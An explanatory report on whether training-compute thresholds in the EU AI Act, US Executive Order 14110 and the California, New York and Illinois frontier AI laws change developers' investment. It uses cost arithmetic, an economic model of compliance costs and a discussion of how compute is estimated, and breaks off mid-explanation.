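# Do compute thresholds in AI law change how much developers invest in frontier training?

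## The rules, and why their lines follow the trend

Compute thresholds in AI law place duties on a developer once training one of its models takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union set the number at 10^25. The US federal government, for a time, and later three US states chose 10^26. Legislators use training compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can in principle check it, and more of it generally produces a more capable model. For these reasons, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using it to decide which models a regulator should look at, though generally not to decide which safeguards each model needs.

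A developer just above a compute threshold must provide reports, evaluations or audits that a developer just below it does not. Some developers might respond by training smaller models or moving money to other research, while others might spend what they had planned. No study has yet isolated the effect, and much of the difficulty comes from how legislators chose the thresholds.

### From operations to dollars

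A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make a chip's rating the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, and about 10,000 of these chips would need a full year to complete 10^26.

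No training run goes flat out, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Engineers call the share of peak speed that a run achieves its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run. The dollar cost then follows from one line of arithmetic:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, it completes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 29 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a common rule of thumb, that run costs about $140 million, and a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million.

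The rule of thumb is now too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate at $3.53. At those prices, a 10^26 run would cost roughly $190 million and $250 million, respectively. Nvidia's newer B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the same format and would need only 31 million chip-hours. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put its implied rental price at $9.52 an hour in late November, which brings the cost to about $290 million. The two articles use different kinds of price, so the comparison between chips is loose, but it doesn't support the usual assumption that a newer chip must make the same run cheaper.

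All of these figures cover the hardware time for one final training run. They exclude staff, data, failed runs and the many smaller experiments that come before it. Large developers also tend to own their chips or lease them for years, so in their case the hourly rate is an estimate of what the chips could earn in other uses.

### Six rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first legal compute threshold, at 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not require companies to run these tests, but Heim and Koessler argue that the duty to report pushed them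 to do so, since an empty report would look irresponsible. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, while the Commerce Department's detailed reporting rule was still a proposal.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notice that its model does not belong in the category. According to the Commission's guidance, the extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, and they end when the provider learns that the Commission has accepted its argument. The threshold was public well before these rules applied. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed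 a press report of it on 7 December 2023, during the final negotiations.

California first tried a stricter rule. The bill text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and costing more than $100 million in compute at average cloud prices, and developers would have had to meet many of its duties before training began. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, keeps the 10^26 threshold but imposes much lighter duties. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the sponsors' concessions: they dropped independent audits, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue above which the heavier duties start from $100 million to $500 million. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold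 has to do little more than report incidents and publish a short notice with items such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, with a separate $5 million test for smaller models that learn from a larger model's outputs (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). The legislature then rewrote the act to match California's law, an example of what IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the "Sacramento Effect". The new text has no cost test and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the compute total (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

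Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* came third. It follows the same template and adds a yearly independent audit, which Illinois is the first state to require, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill went from the Senate vote to the governor's signature in six and a half weeks (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, 2026). The three laws are so alike that DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard.

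| Rule and line | Announced and passed | Applied and enforced | What crossing the line requires | What the line classifies | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110: 10^26 | Issued 30 Oct 2023; no legislative vote | Detailed reporting rule proposed 11 Sept 2024; order revoked Jan 2025 | Report training plans, weight security and red-team results | The model; its developer reports | Heim and Koessler; *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |
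| EU AI Act: 10^25 | Line public 7 Dec 2023; adopted 13 June 2024 | Applied 2 Aug 2025; fines from 2 Aug 2026; models already on the market have until 2 Aug 2027 | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | The model; its provider carries the duties | European Commission; Open Future |
| California SB 1047: 10^26 and $100 million | Introduced Feb 2024; passed, then vetoed Sept 2024 | Never | Before training: security, a shutdown capability, a written safety protocol. From 2026: yearly audits | The model; its developer carries the duties | AGORA |
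| California SB 53: 10^26; heavier tier above $500 million revenue | Final amendments 5 Sept 2025; signed 29 Sept 2025 | Applied and enforceable from 1 Jan 2026 | All: a transparency report per model, incident reports within 15 days. Heavier tier: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The developer | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection; IAPP |
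| New York RAISE Act: 10^26; same tier | First version passed June 2025, signed 19 Dec 2025; final version signed 27 March 2026 | Applies and becomes enforceable 1 Jan 2027 | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours. Heavier tier: also a filed disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | The developer | New York State Senate; Pozza and colleagues |
| Illinois SB 315: 10^26; same tier | Senate vote 21 May 2026; passed 29 May; signed 6 July 2026 | Disclosure from 1 Jan 2027; framework and audit from 1 Jan 2028 | Close to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit for the heavier tier | The developer | Illinois General Assembly; DWT |

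As of early December 2026, only two of the six rules are in force. The EU's has applied for sixteen months, and breaches have been punishable by fines for the last four. California's took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). For almost a year before that, after the federal rule was revoked, no US rule with a 10^26 threshold applied. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer planning a data centre therefore has to guess which duties will survive.

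The EU applies its threshold to each model separately, while the state laws also use theirs to classify the developer. An EU provider with ten models, one of them above 10^25, has systemic-risk duties only for that one, and each new model it trains is assessed separately. Under the state laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26. If its revenue is above $500 million, it must then write a single safety framework covering all its models over the threshold. A second such model requires another transparency report but not another framework. A large company that has already crossed the threshold therefore has much less reason to keep its next model below it than a company that has never crossed.

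### Where the numbers came from

Regulators set the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds at or a little above the training compute of the largest models at the time. Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous.

Heim and Koessler sort possible thresholds by their distance from the frontier in mid-2024. Frontier models had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so a threshold of 10^26 would cover only models larger than any then known, while a threshold of 10^25 would also cover the leading existing models. The executive order set the higher threshold, which was about five times the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that large. The EU set the lower threshold, which covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra from the start, according to outside estimates of their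 compute.

The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, gives the purpose of the 10^25 line as "to capture the most advanced models" and estimates the cost of reaching it at tens of millions of euros, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. In TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a report on a press briefing after the deal, the Commission confirmed that it wanted to cover the current generation of frontier models but maintained that lawmakers had not considered whether particular ones, such as GPT-4, would fall inside. Even on that account, lawmakers based the number on the state of the art.

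The states appear to have inherited their threshold from the federal executive order. SB 1047 adopted the order's figure of 10^26 operations, SB 53 took it from SB 1047, and New York and Illinois then aligned with California. When SB 53 took effect, the figure was more than two years old and still reflected the frontier of 2023.

The states dropped SB 1047's cost test, which changes how the threshold works over time. Under SB 1047, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s would have cost less than $100 million once the rental price fell below about $1.43 an hour. From then on, the dollar condition would have determined when duties began, and developers could have used more compute before reaching it as chips got cheaper. A threshold fixed in operations doesn't adjust this way, so more small companies can afford to reach it as a dollar buys more operations.

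Officials can change the thresholds, though so far they haven't. The Commission may amend the EU figure by a delegated act, which needs no new legislation, and California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year from 2027 on whether the state's definitions need updating. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, recommends using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. A regulator who took that advice would have to keep moving the threshold as the frontier advanced, which would tie it even more closely to the trend.

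### A crossing date that the trend sets

Suppose the largest training run so far used an amount of compute C, the legal line is L, and the largest runs grow by a factor g each year. The frontier then reaches the line after

t = log(L / C) ÷ log(g) years.

Heim and Koessler put g at about 4, and other estimates are as high as 5. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, with training compute at a fifth of 10^26 operations. From that starting point, the formula gives 12 to 14 months to reach 10^26. When the executive order was issued that October, someone who didn't know what it required could therefore have forecast that some developer would pass 10^26 around the spring of 2024.

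The official record for July 2024 showed no model above the order's threshold. This is weak evidence that the order made developers hold back, because a delay of a few months is well within the error of the forecast. The growth rate is an average over many models since 2010, outsiders had to estimate GPT-4's compute, a new cluster can easily come online a few months late, and a developer could have crossed the threshold without announcing it. A crossing in April 2024, six months after the order, would have been equally weak evidence that the rule was ineffective.

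The EU's dates show the same thing on a larger scale. The 10^25 threshold began to apply just under 20 months after it was first publicly reported, and at fourfold growth a year, the frontier rises tenfold in that time. If the trend held, a threshold set at the frontier was only a tenth of the frontier by the time it applied. Any chart of training spending over those months will rise steeply before and after both dates, whatever effect the Act had.

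Statisticians call this problem confounding. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, so the two move together even when neither affects the other. Here the confounder is the growth of frontier training, which guided legislators' choice of threshold and also drives what developers spend. Training runs could therefore pass a threshold within a few years without the threshold having raised spending, or stay just below it because growth slowed.

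Several factors affect that growth at once, and they pull in different directions. Budgets and chip supply push training runs upward. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability needs, so a developer may stay under a line simply because it no longer needs to cross it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that these improvements are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. Erben and colleagues also describe a shift from gains that came mostly from one large initial training run toward gains from extra computation while a model answers and from data that other models generate. A developer following that shift might, for purely technical reasons, train a smaller model than the old trend implied. Chip prices also change the cost of a run. The 4.7% rise in the B200's rental price in the last week of November added about $13 million to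 the cost of a 10^26 run, thirteen times the maximum civil penalty under SB 53. A penalty is only part of what a rule costs a developer, but the comparison gives some sense of how much costs vary for reasons unrelated to the law.

Measuring a rule's effect requires an estimate of how much developers would have spent over the same months, with the same chips, prices and rivals, had the rule not existed. This estimate is the no-rule forecast, which economists call the counterfactual, and the rule's effect is actual spending minus the forecast. In an invented example, a developer spends $200 million on its largest run in the year before a threshold applies and $500 million in the year after. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the $300 million increase to the rule. But if the developer would have spent $600 million without the rule, the rule reduced investment by $100 million, and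 if it would have spent $450 million, the rule increased investment by $50 million. The same spending record can therefore imply a positive or negative effect, depending on the forecast.

The forecast also has to start before the rule could have influenced anyone, which is usually earlier than the date the law applies. Developers commit to chips and data centres long before a training run begins, so one that expects a duty in 2027 can change its plans in 2025. For the EU threshold, the last month before any such influence is probably November 2023. For the 10^26 threshold it is September 2023, half a year after GPT-4 came out, when there were hardly any models of that size to base a trend on.

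## Stating the effect and how large it could be

A threshold might change how much a developer spends on one training run, on all the compute it uses for research, or on its capital budget for chips and data centres. A rule can lower spending on a training run without changing the capital budget, since a developer that cuts a run by a fifth still has the chips and will probably use them for something else.

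### Seven responses

| Response | Compute in the run | Total spending on AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Trim the run to stay at the line | Falls | Falls, or moves to other uses |
| Cancel the run | Falls to zero | Falls, or moves to other uses |
| Relabel: count, split or time the compute so that the reported figure stays below the line | Reported figure falls, real figure doesn't | Unchanged |
| Move money to experiments or to running models | Falls | Roughly unchanged |
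| Relocate, or withhold the model from one market | Unchanged | Moves between places, or unchanged |
| Hurry to finish before a deadline | Comes earlier, and may be smaller | Rises before the date and dips after it |
| Invest more because the law is now clear | Rises | Rises |

Of these, moving money to running models is the hardest to attribute to thresholds, because developers were already shifting that way for technical reasons. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that more inference, the computation a model does while it answers, could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one trained above it. This substitution is limited because extra inference eventually adds little to what a given model can do. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might get little benefit from most of it.

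At least one developer has reportedly withheld a model. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. That decision was about where to release a model, and it doesn't show that Meta trained a smaller one. Meta's complaint was also about European rules in general, so the decision can't be attributed to the 10^25 threshold.

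In *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page against the RAISE Act, the American Innovators Network predicts that businesses would leave New York for friendlier places. The final act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to Pozza and colleagues. A developer that moved its engineers to Texas would therefore still be covered unless it also stopped serving New Yorkers. Few developers would give up that market to avoid the final act's duties.

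The benefit of releasing a model early depends on the transition rules. The EU gave models already on the market two extra years to comply, so a provider with a nearly finished model had a reason to release it in July 2025. There is much less reason to release early in New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, because a company that has already trained a model above 10^26 operations will be a frontier developer on that date whether or not it has released the model. Releasing in December 2026 would save it only one transparency report.

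The last response in the table, which gets less attention than the others, would make a threshold raise investment. A June 2026 commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a frontier developer's proposal to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then bar states from adding their own. A company that asks for this presumably finds the existing duties bearable and dislikes the uncertainty more. It may also want to prevent stricter state laws, which would be a reason to lobby but not to spend more on training. The European Commission has presented its Code of Practice for general-purpose models as a clarification of what providers must do. But following the code creates no legal presumption that a provider complies with the AI Act, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its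 General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), so some uncertainty remains.

### Deterrence, paperwork and gaming

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that it would deter development, and the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry site, attributes Governor Newsom's veto to "concerns of stifled innovation". The argument had some basis in the bill's terms. Many of the bill's duties applied before training, when developers didn't yet know what the model would be worth. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the model's compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, a risk that developers couldn't cap by spending more on lawyers.

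Critics of other rules made similar arguments, often about open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and change. The think tank ITIF objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that the proposed federal reporting duties assume a model of ownership that open-source projects don't fit. The AI Alliance's *RAISE Act Campaign* predicted that the first version of New York's law would have a "chilling effect" on these projects. Both forecasts come from interested or sceptical parties, and neither estimates how large the loss would be.

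On the other side, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register models above a threshold has little downside beyond giving some companies more paperwork than regulators intended. It limits this argument to rules about process, and calls for carefully weighing the costs and benefits of rules that would stop a developer from deploying a model in certain ways. Its view of registration is therefore compatible with the objections to SB 1047. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks even the EU's heavier duties are manageable, writing in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that, with one exception, "big companies should not have too much trouble complying". Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that regulating without a threshold could deter more investment, because the regulator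 might have to demand expensive capability tests from every startup.

The gaming argument is that developers would find ways to avoid a threshold. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) invokes Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure becomes less useful once people are rewarded for hitting it. The early rules left open how to count operations when a model stores its numbers at low precision or when developers split training into separate pieces. Under the federal order, a developer could also easily avoid the lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequence data under half of the total, and face the general threshold instead. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) predicts that developers will limit training compute and make up the difference with other techniques. It draws heavily on Hooker, who led Cohere's research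 lab, so the two papers are closer to one argument than to two independent ones. Neither reports a developer avoiding a threshold in these ways.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game because a developer with a given architecture and algorithm can't cut it without making the model less capable. They don't count better algorithms as evasion, since the field improves them anyway. However, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that a threshold gives developers one more reason to reduce compute, a cost they already want to cut. It contrasts them with banks, which want to grow even though American law regulates larger banks more strictly.

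These positions are compatible on the question of spending. If a developer near a threshold puts more effort into efficiency and then trains a smaller model, it spends less on that run, whether or not this counts as gaming the threshold. Heim and Koessler's reply is stronger as a defence of the threshold as a safety filter than as a prediction that investment won't change.

The scope for relabelling also depends on which training stages the law counts. Heim and Koessler would count only the large initial training run. They report that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to that run's compute, and up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Under their definition, a developer could stay below the threshold by moving work into later training stages. California's law, like New York's, prevents this by counting those stages too, as JD Supra's *California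 SB 53* explains. A developer could also conceal its compute outright, but a Transformer article calls it hard to imagine that a company would spend hundreds of millions on a model and also lie to the government about it.

### A model of the choice

The deterrence argument and Heim and Koessler's reply each describe one side of a developer's choice between accepting the legal duties and accepting a smaller AI model. A simple economic model shows when each option is cheaper. Here, "training investment" means the compute cost of one training run.

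Suppose a run with training compute C is worth aC^b to the developer and costs pC, where a sets the scale of the run's value and p is the price of one operation. The exponent b is between 0 and 1, so each extra operation adds less value than the one before. With b = 0.5, doubling the compute raises the run's value by about 41%. A run above the legal threshold T also incurs a fixed compliance cost F, however far above T it is. Economists call such a jump in cost a notch.

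Without the rule, the developer adds compute until the next operation is worth exactly what it costs, which happens when abC^(b − 1) = p. Let K be the cost of the run it would choose. Multiplying both sides of that condition by C shows that the run is worth K/b. If r is T divided by the run's compute, trimming the run to the line reduces its worth from K/b to Kr^b/b and its cost from K to rK. The developer's net loss is

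loss from trimming = K[(1 − r^b)/b − (1 − r)]

It trims when this loss is smaller than F.

With b = 0.5, the loss simplifies to K(1 − √r)². If F is 1% of K, the developer is indifferent when √r = 0.9, or r = 0.81, which means the planned run is 1.23 times T. Trimming that run to T saves 19% of K in compute but gives up value equal to 20% of K, since the run was worth 2K and loses a tenth of its value. The net loss is 1% of K, which equals the compliance cost. Developers therefore trim planned runs between T and 1.23 times T, by at most 19%, and train larger runs as planned. If F is 5% of K, they trim planned runs of up to 1.66 times T, and the largest cut is 40%.

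A small F can cause a fairly large cut because a developer near its preferred size hardly cares about the last few operations, which are worth only slightly more than they cost. How quickly it starts to care depends on b:

| b | F = 1% of K: band ends at | Largest cut | F = 5% of K: band ends at | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.18 × T | 15% | 1.46 × T | 32% |
| 0.5 | 1.23 × T | 19% | 1.66 × T | 40% |
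| 0.8 | 1.42 × T | 30% | 2.52 × T | 60% |

Outsiders are unlikely to be able to measure b, since even the developer can only guess what a slightly smaller model would have earned. If customers mostly choose the best model, falling just behind a rival costs a developer far more than a smooth curve implies, and a developer racing for first place may not trim at all.

In this model, a threshold never makes a developer cancel a training run. A run exactly at the threshold has no compliance cost and is still profitable, so the developer would always prefer it to no run. A threshold could cause cancellations only if a smaller AI model were worthless or the legal duties also applied below the threshold.

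The growth of frontier training limits the effect much more than the value of b does. A developer whose runs grow 4.5-fold a year passes through the band from T to 1.23T in about seven weeks. If it trains one flagship model a year, the run has about a 14% chance of landing in the band, where the average cut is about 10%. The expected reduction in that year's flagship spending is 1.4%, or around $3 million for a run near 10^26 at the October 2026 transaction price. If F is 5% of K, the expected reduction is about 7%. Both figures apply to the year of crossing, and by the next year the developer's preferred run is well above the band.

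Developers that scale up more slowly are more exposed. One whose runs grow by half each year spends six months in the narrower band, and one whose budget stops growing when its runs are just above the threshold could stay there indefinitely. The objection is therefore more plausible for open-source projects than for OpenAI or Google, provided that those projects can afford a run of that size.

### What compliance costs

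The most detailed estimate of F comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules than those under negotiation. The analysis estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, which was the most demanding version at the time. It assumes that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on internal evaluations for a model trained with 10^24 operations, and that the work would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in compute. Outside evaluators and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management bring the total to about €980,000 for a model at 10^25 and €1.4 million at 10^26.

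The Future Society calls these compliance costs negligible, at 0.42% and 0.07% of the total investment in each model. But its total includes buying the hardware, and the chips alone come to €1.36 billion at 10^26. A developer that shrinks a training run still owns its chips, so it saves something closer to their rental value. On that basis, a 10^25 run costs about $19 million, and the same compliance costs are roughly 5% of that, about twelve times The Future Society's 0.42%.

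Most American estimates of the compliance work are in hours. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for reporting under the executive order estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides this by 15 to get 333 hours each. He adds that three industry groups called the official total far too low, and he cites a much higher figure of $570,000 to $815,500 a year from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who is not an expert on frontier training. For the June 2025 version of New York's bill, Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to estimate the work. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. That version required outside audits, which the final act does not.

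Dividing F by pT, the cost of a run exactly at the threshold, makes these figures easier to compare. With b = 0.5, the band ends at (1 + √(F/pT))² times T. The table uses H100 transaction prices from October 2026, treats one euro as one dollar, and values an hour of work at $100.61, the rate for lawyers in a California cost study that Rinehart cites.

| Estimate | Line | F | Share of a run at the line | Band ends at | Time in band at 4.5-fold growth |
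|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Government, 333 hours | 10^26 | $34,000 | 0.02% | 1.03 × T | 6 days |
| Rinehart, 2,810 hours | 10^26 | $283,000 | 0.15% | 1.08 × T | 2.6 weeks |
| Payments executive, upper figure | 10^26 | $815,500 | 0.43% | 1.14 × T | 4.4 weeks |
| The Future Society | 10^26 | $1.4 million | 0.74% | 1.18 × T | 5.7 weeks |
| The Future Society | 10^25 | $980,000 | 5.2% | 1.51 × T | 14 weeks |

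None of the five sources estimates the cost of complying with a law now in force, and The Future Society left out some duties in the final EU AI Act, such as securing the model against theft. Still, the difference between the two thresholds is large enough to hold even if the estimates are well off. Much of the compliance work costs the same at any size, while a training run at 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth as much as one at 10^26, so the EU threshold gives developers near it a much stronger reason to cut compute. Frontier developers' largest models passed that threshold long ago, but it could still influence smaller companies and makers of mid-sized models.

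*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a far larger estimate, that complying with the EU Act could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system. That figure is for individual AI systems and comes from 2021, before the Act had a compute threshold. Using it as F/K in the model would make it appear that developers would trim runs of up to 2.9 times T. The Code of Practice contains no cost figure, only the remark, reported in *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

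The share will also change over time, in a direction that's hard to predict. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, AI tools should make some compliance tasks cheaper. That would lower F and therefore the share, while cheaper chips would raise the share by reducing pT. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of operations per dollar every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. One such doubling, with F unchanged, would raise the European share from 5% to 10% and extend the band from 1.51 to about 1.75 times the line.

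### One duty per developer, or one per model

The model so far covers a single training run. For a developer with several runs, the relevant cost is the part of F that it avoids by keeping the next run below the threshold. Under SB 53, most of the cost comes when a developer first crosses the threshold. After that, keeping a second model below it saves little more than the cost of the transparency report that, according to ZwillGen, is due for each new or substantially modified frontier model.

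In an invented example, a developer pays $1 million for a safety framework and staff when it first crosses the threshold, T, plus $200,000 for a report on that model. If a training run at T costs $190 million, the band for the first model extends to 1.17 times T. A second model requires only another $200,000 report, so its band ends at 1.07 times T. If the law imposed no duties per model, the band would disappear after the first crossing.

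Even before the first crossing, the incentive is weaker than the full $1.2 million implies. A developer that expects to pass 10^26 next year in any case can only postpone the cost of the framework by a year.

The proposed federal rule would have worked similarly. Once a company had filed one report, it would have had to keep filing every quarter. If it dropped below the threshold, it could have stopped only after seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. Those reports could have been short, but training a smaller model would have saved the company almost nothing for 21 months.

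The EU's duties apply to each model, so a provider that trains three mid-sized models a year faces the incentive three times. Its strength for later models depends on how much compliance work carries over from earlier ones. Signatories to the Code of Practice can skip independent outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. On The Future Society's figures, this would narrow the band at 10^25 only from 1.51 to 1.47 times the threshold. If the quality management system also carries over, the band narrows to about 1.36 times the threshold, which is still wider than any of the American estimates produce.

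### Delay, liability, secrecy and reputation

The published estimates count mainly staff time and outside evaluators. Delay could easily cost more. With b = 0.5, a run is worth twice what it costs, so if a model earns that value evenly over twelve months before a better one replaces it, a month's delay costs about 17% of K. If crossing the threshold caused that delay, developers would shrink runs planned at up to nearly three times T to stay below it. The Future Society allows four months for the additional internal evaluations at 10^25 and more than five at 10^26, but a developer can do much of this work while training continues. Neither the EU's Act nor California's requires a developer to wait for a regulator's permission before releasing a model.

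When fines grow with compute, as they would have under SB 1047, liability reduces the size of covered runs however far they are above the threshold, whereas a developer can outgrow the notch created by a fixed cost. Suppose a developer thought it had a one-in-ten chance of a fine equal to 10% of its compute cost. That would raise the expected price of every operation above the threshold by 1%, and with b = 0.5 the developer would make each covered run about 2% smaller. SB 53's fixed cap of $1 million per violation removes this effect almost entirely.

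The value of secrecy is harder to estimate in dollars. Under the federal proposal, companies would have told the Commerce Department each quarter about training planned for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The department promised confidentiality but acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive". If a developer valued the risk of a leak at $10 million, its band at the 10^26 threshold would extend to 1.5 times the threshold, compared with 1.03 times using the official estimate of hours.

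Having a model classed as a systemic risk under European law could hurt or help a developer's reputation. Some customers may avoid the model, while investors may take the label as proof that the company belongs at the frontier. If the label is worth more to a developer than the duties cost, F is negative, and a company planning a training run slightly below the threshold would have a reason to make the run larger.

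## Gathering data on compute and spending

The model predicts small cuts to individual training runs, but most published figures describe whole companies. Five measures are available, and those that capture the effect most directly are the hardest to obtain. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips, data centres and companies, produces most of the estimates.

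| Measure | Who publishes it | Size of the error | Responses it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per model | Epoch AI; a few developers | Small if the developer gives the model's size and data; a factor of two or more otherwise | Trimming, relabelling, hurrying |
| Dollars per final run | Epoch AI | Up to a factor of about five, even when the compute is certain | Trimming, in money |
| A developer's total research compute | Stock-market filings; leaks to the press | Small in filings, larger in leaks | Moving money from final runs to other uses |
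| Capital spending | Large companies' accounts | Small, but the total covers much besides training | Investing more or less over several years |
| Stock of chips and data centres | Epoch AI | A range of 10% to 15% for OpenAI's share of the world total | Relocation |

### Compute per model

Developers rarely publish a model's training compute, so Epoch estimates it in one of three ways, depending on what it can find out.

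If the developer gives the model's size and the amount of text it trained on, the calculation is short. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 training operations, the same figure as in Epoch AI's list of large models.

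The next method multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation. It can work without the developer's help, because outsiders can sometimes size a cluster from satellite images. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, those ranges imply between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 operations. Yet Epoch's list puts the same model at 6.4 × 10^25. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, that figure implies utilisation of only about 21%. Utilisation that low can't be ruled out, and data on it are scarce. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models when it studied what drives the growth of training compute. GPT-4.5 therefore falls above or below the American threshold depending on the method.

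When a language model's developer discloses none of this, Epoch AI estimates the model's compute from its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then finds the compute that matches the new model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute, sometimes a whole family at once, and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

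That error is much larger than the trimming band, which ends at 1.23 times the threshold if compliance costs 1% of a run. Of all the models in the check, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and a Llama-3 model were the closest below the European threshold, and the method put both above it. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. The Llama-3 model used 6.3 × 10^24, but the method estimated 2.0 × 10^25.

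Random errors would at least matter less as the sample grew. The more serious problem is that the method assumes a level of algorithmic efficiency. A developer with better algorithms gets the same score from less compute, so what the method recovers is

estimated compute = actual compute × (actual efficiency ÷ assumed efficiency)

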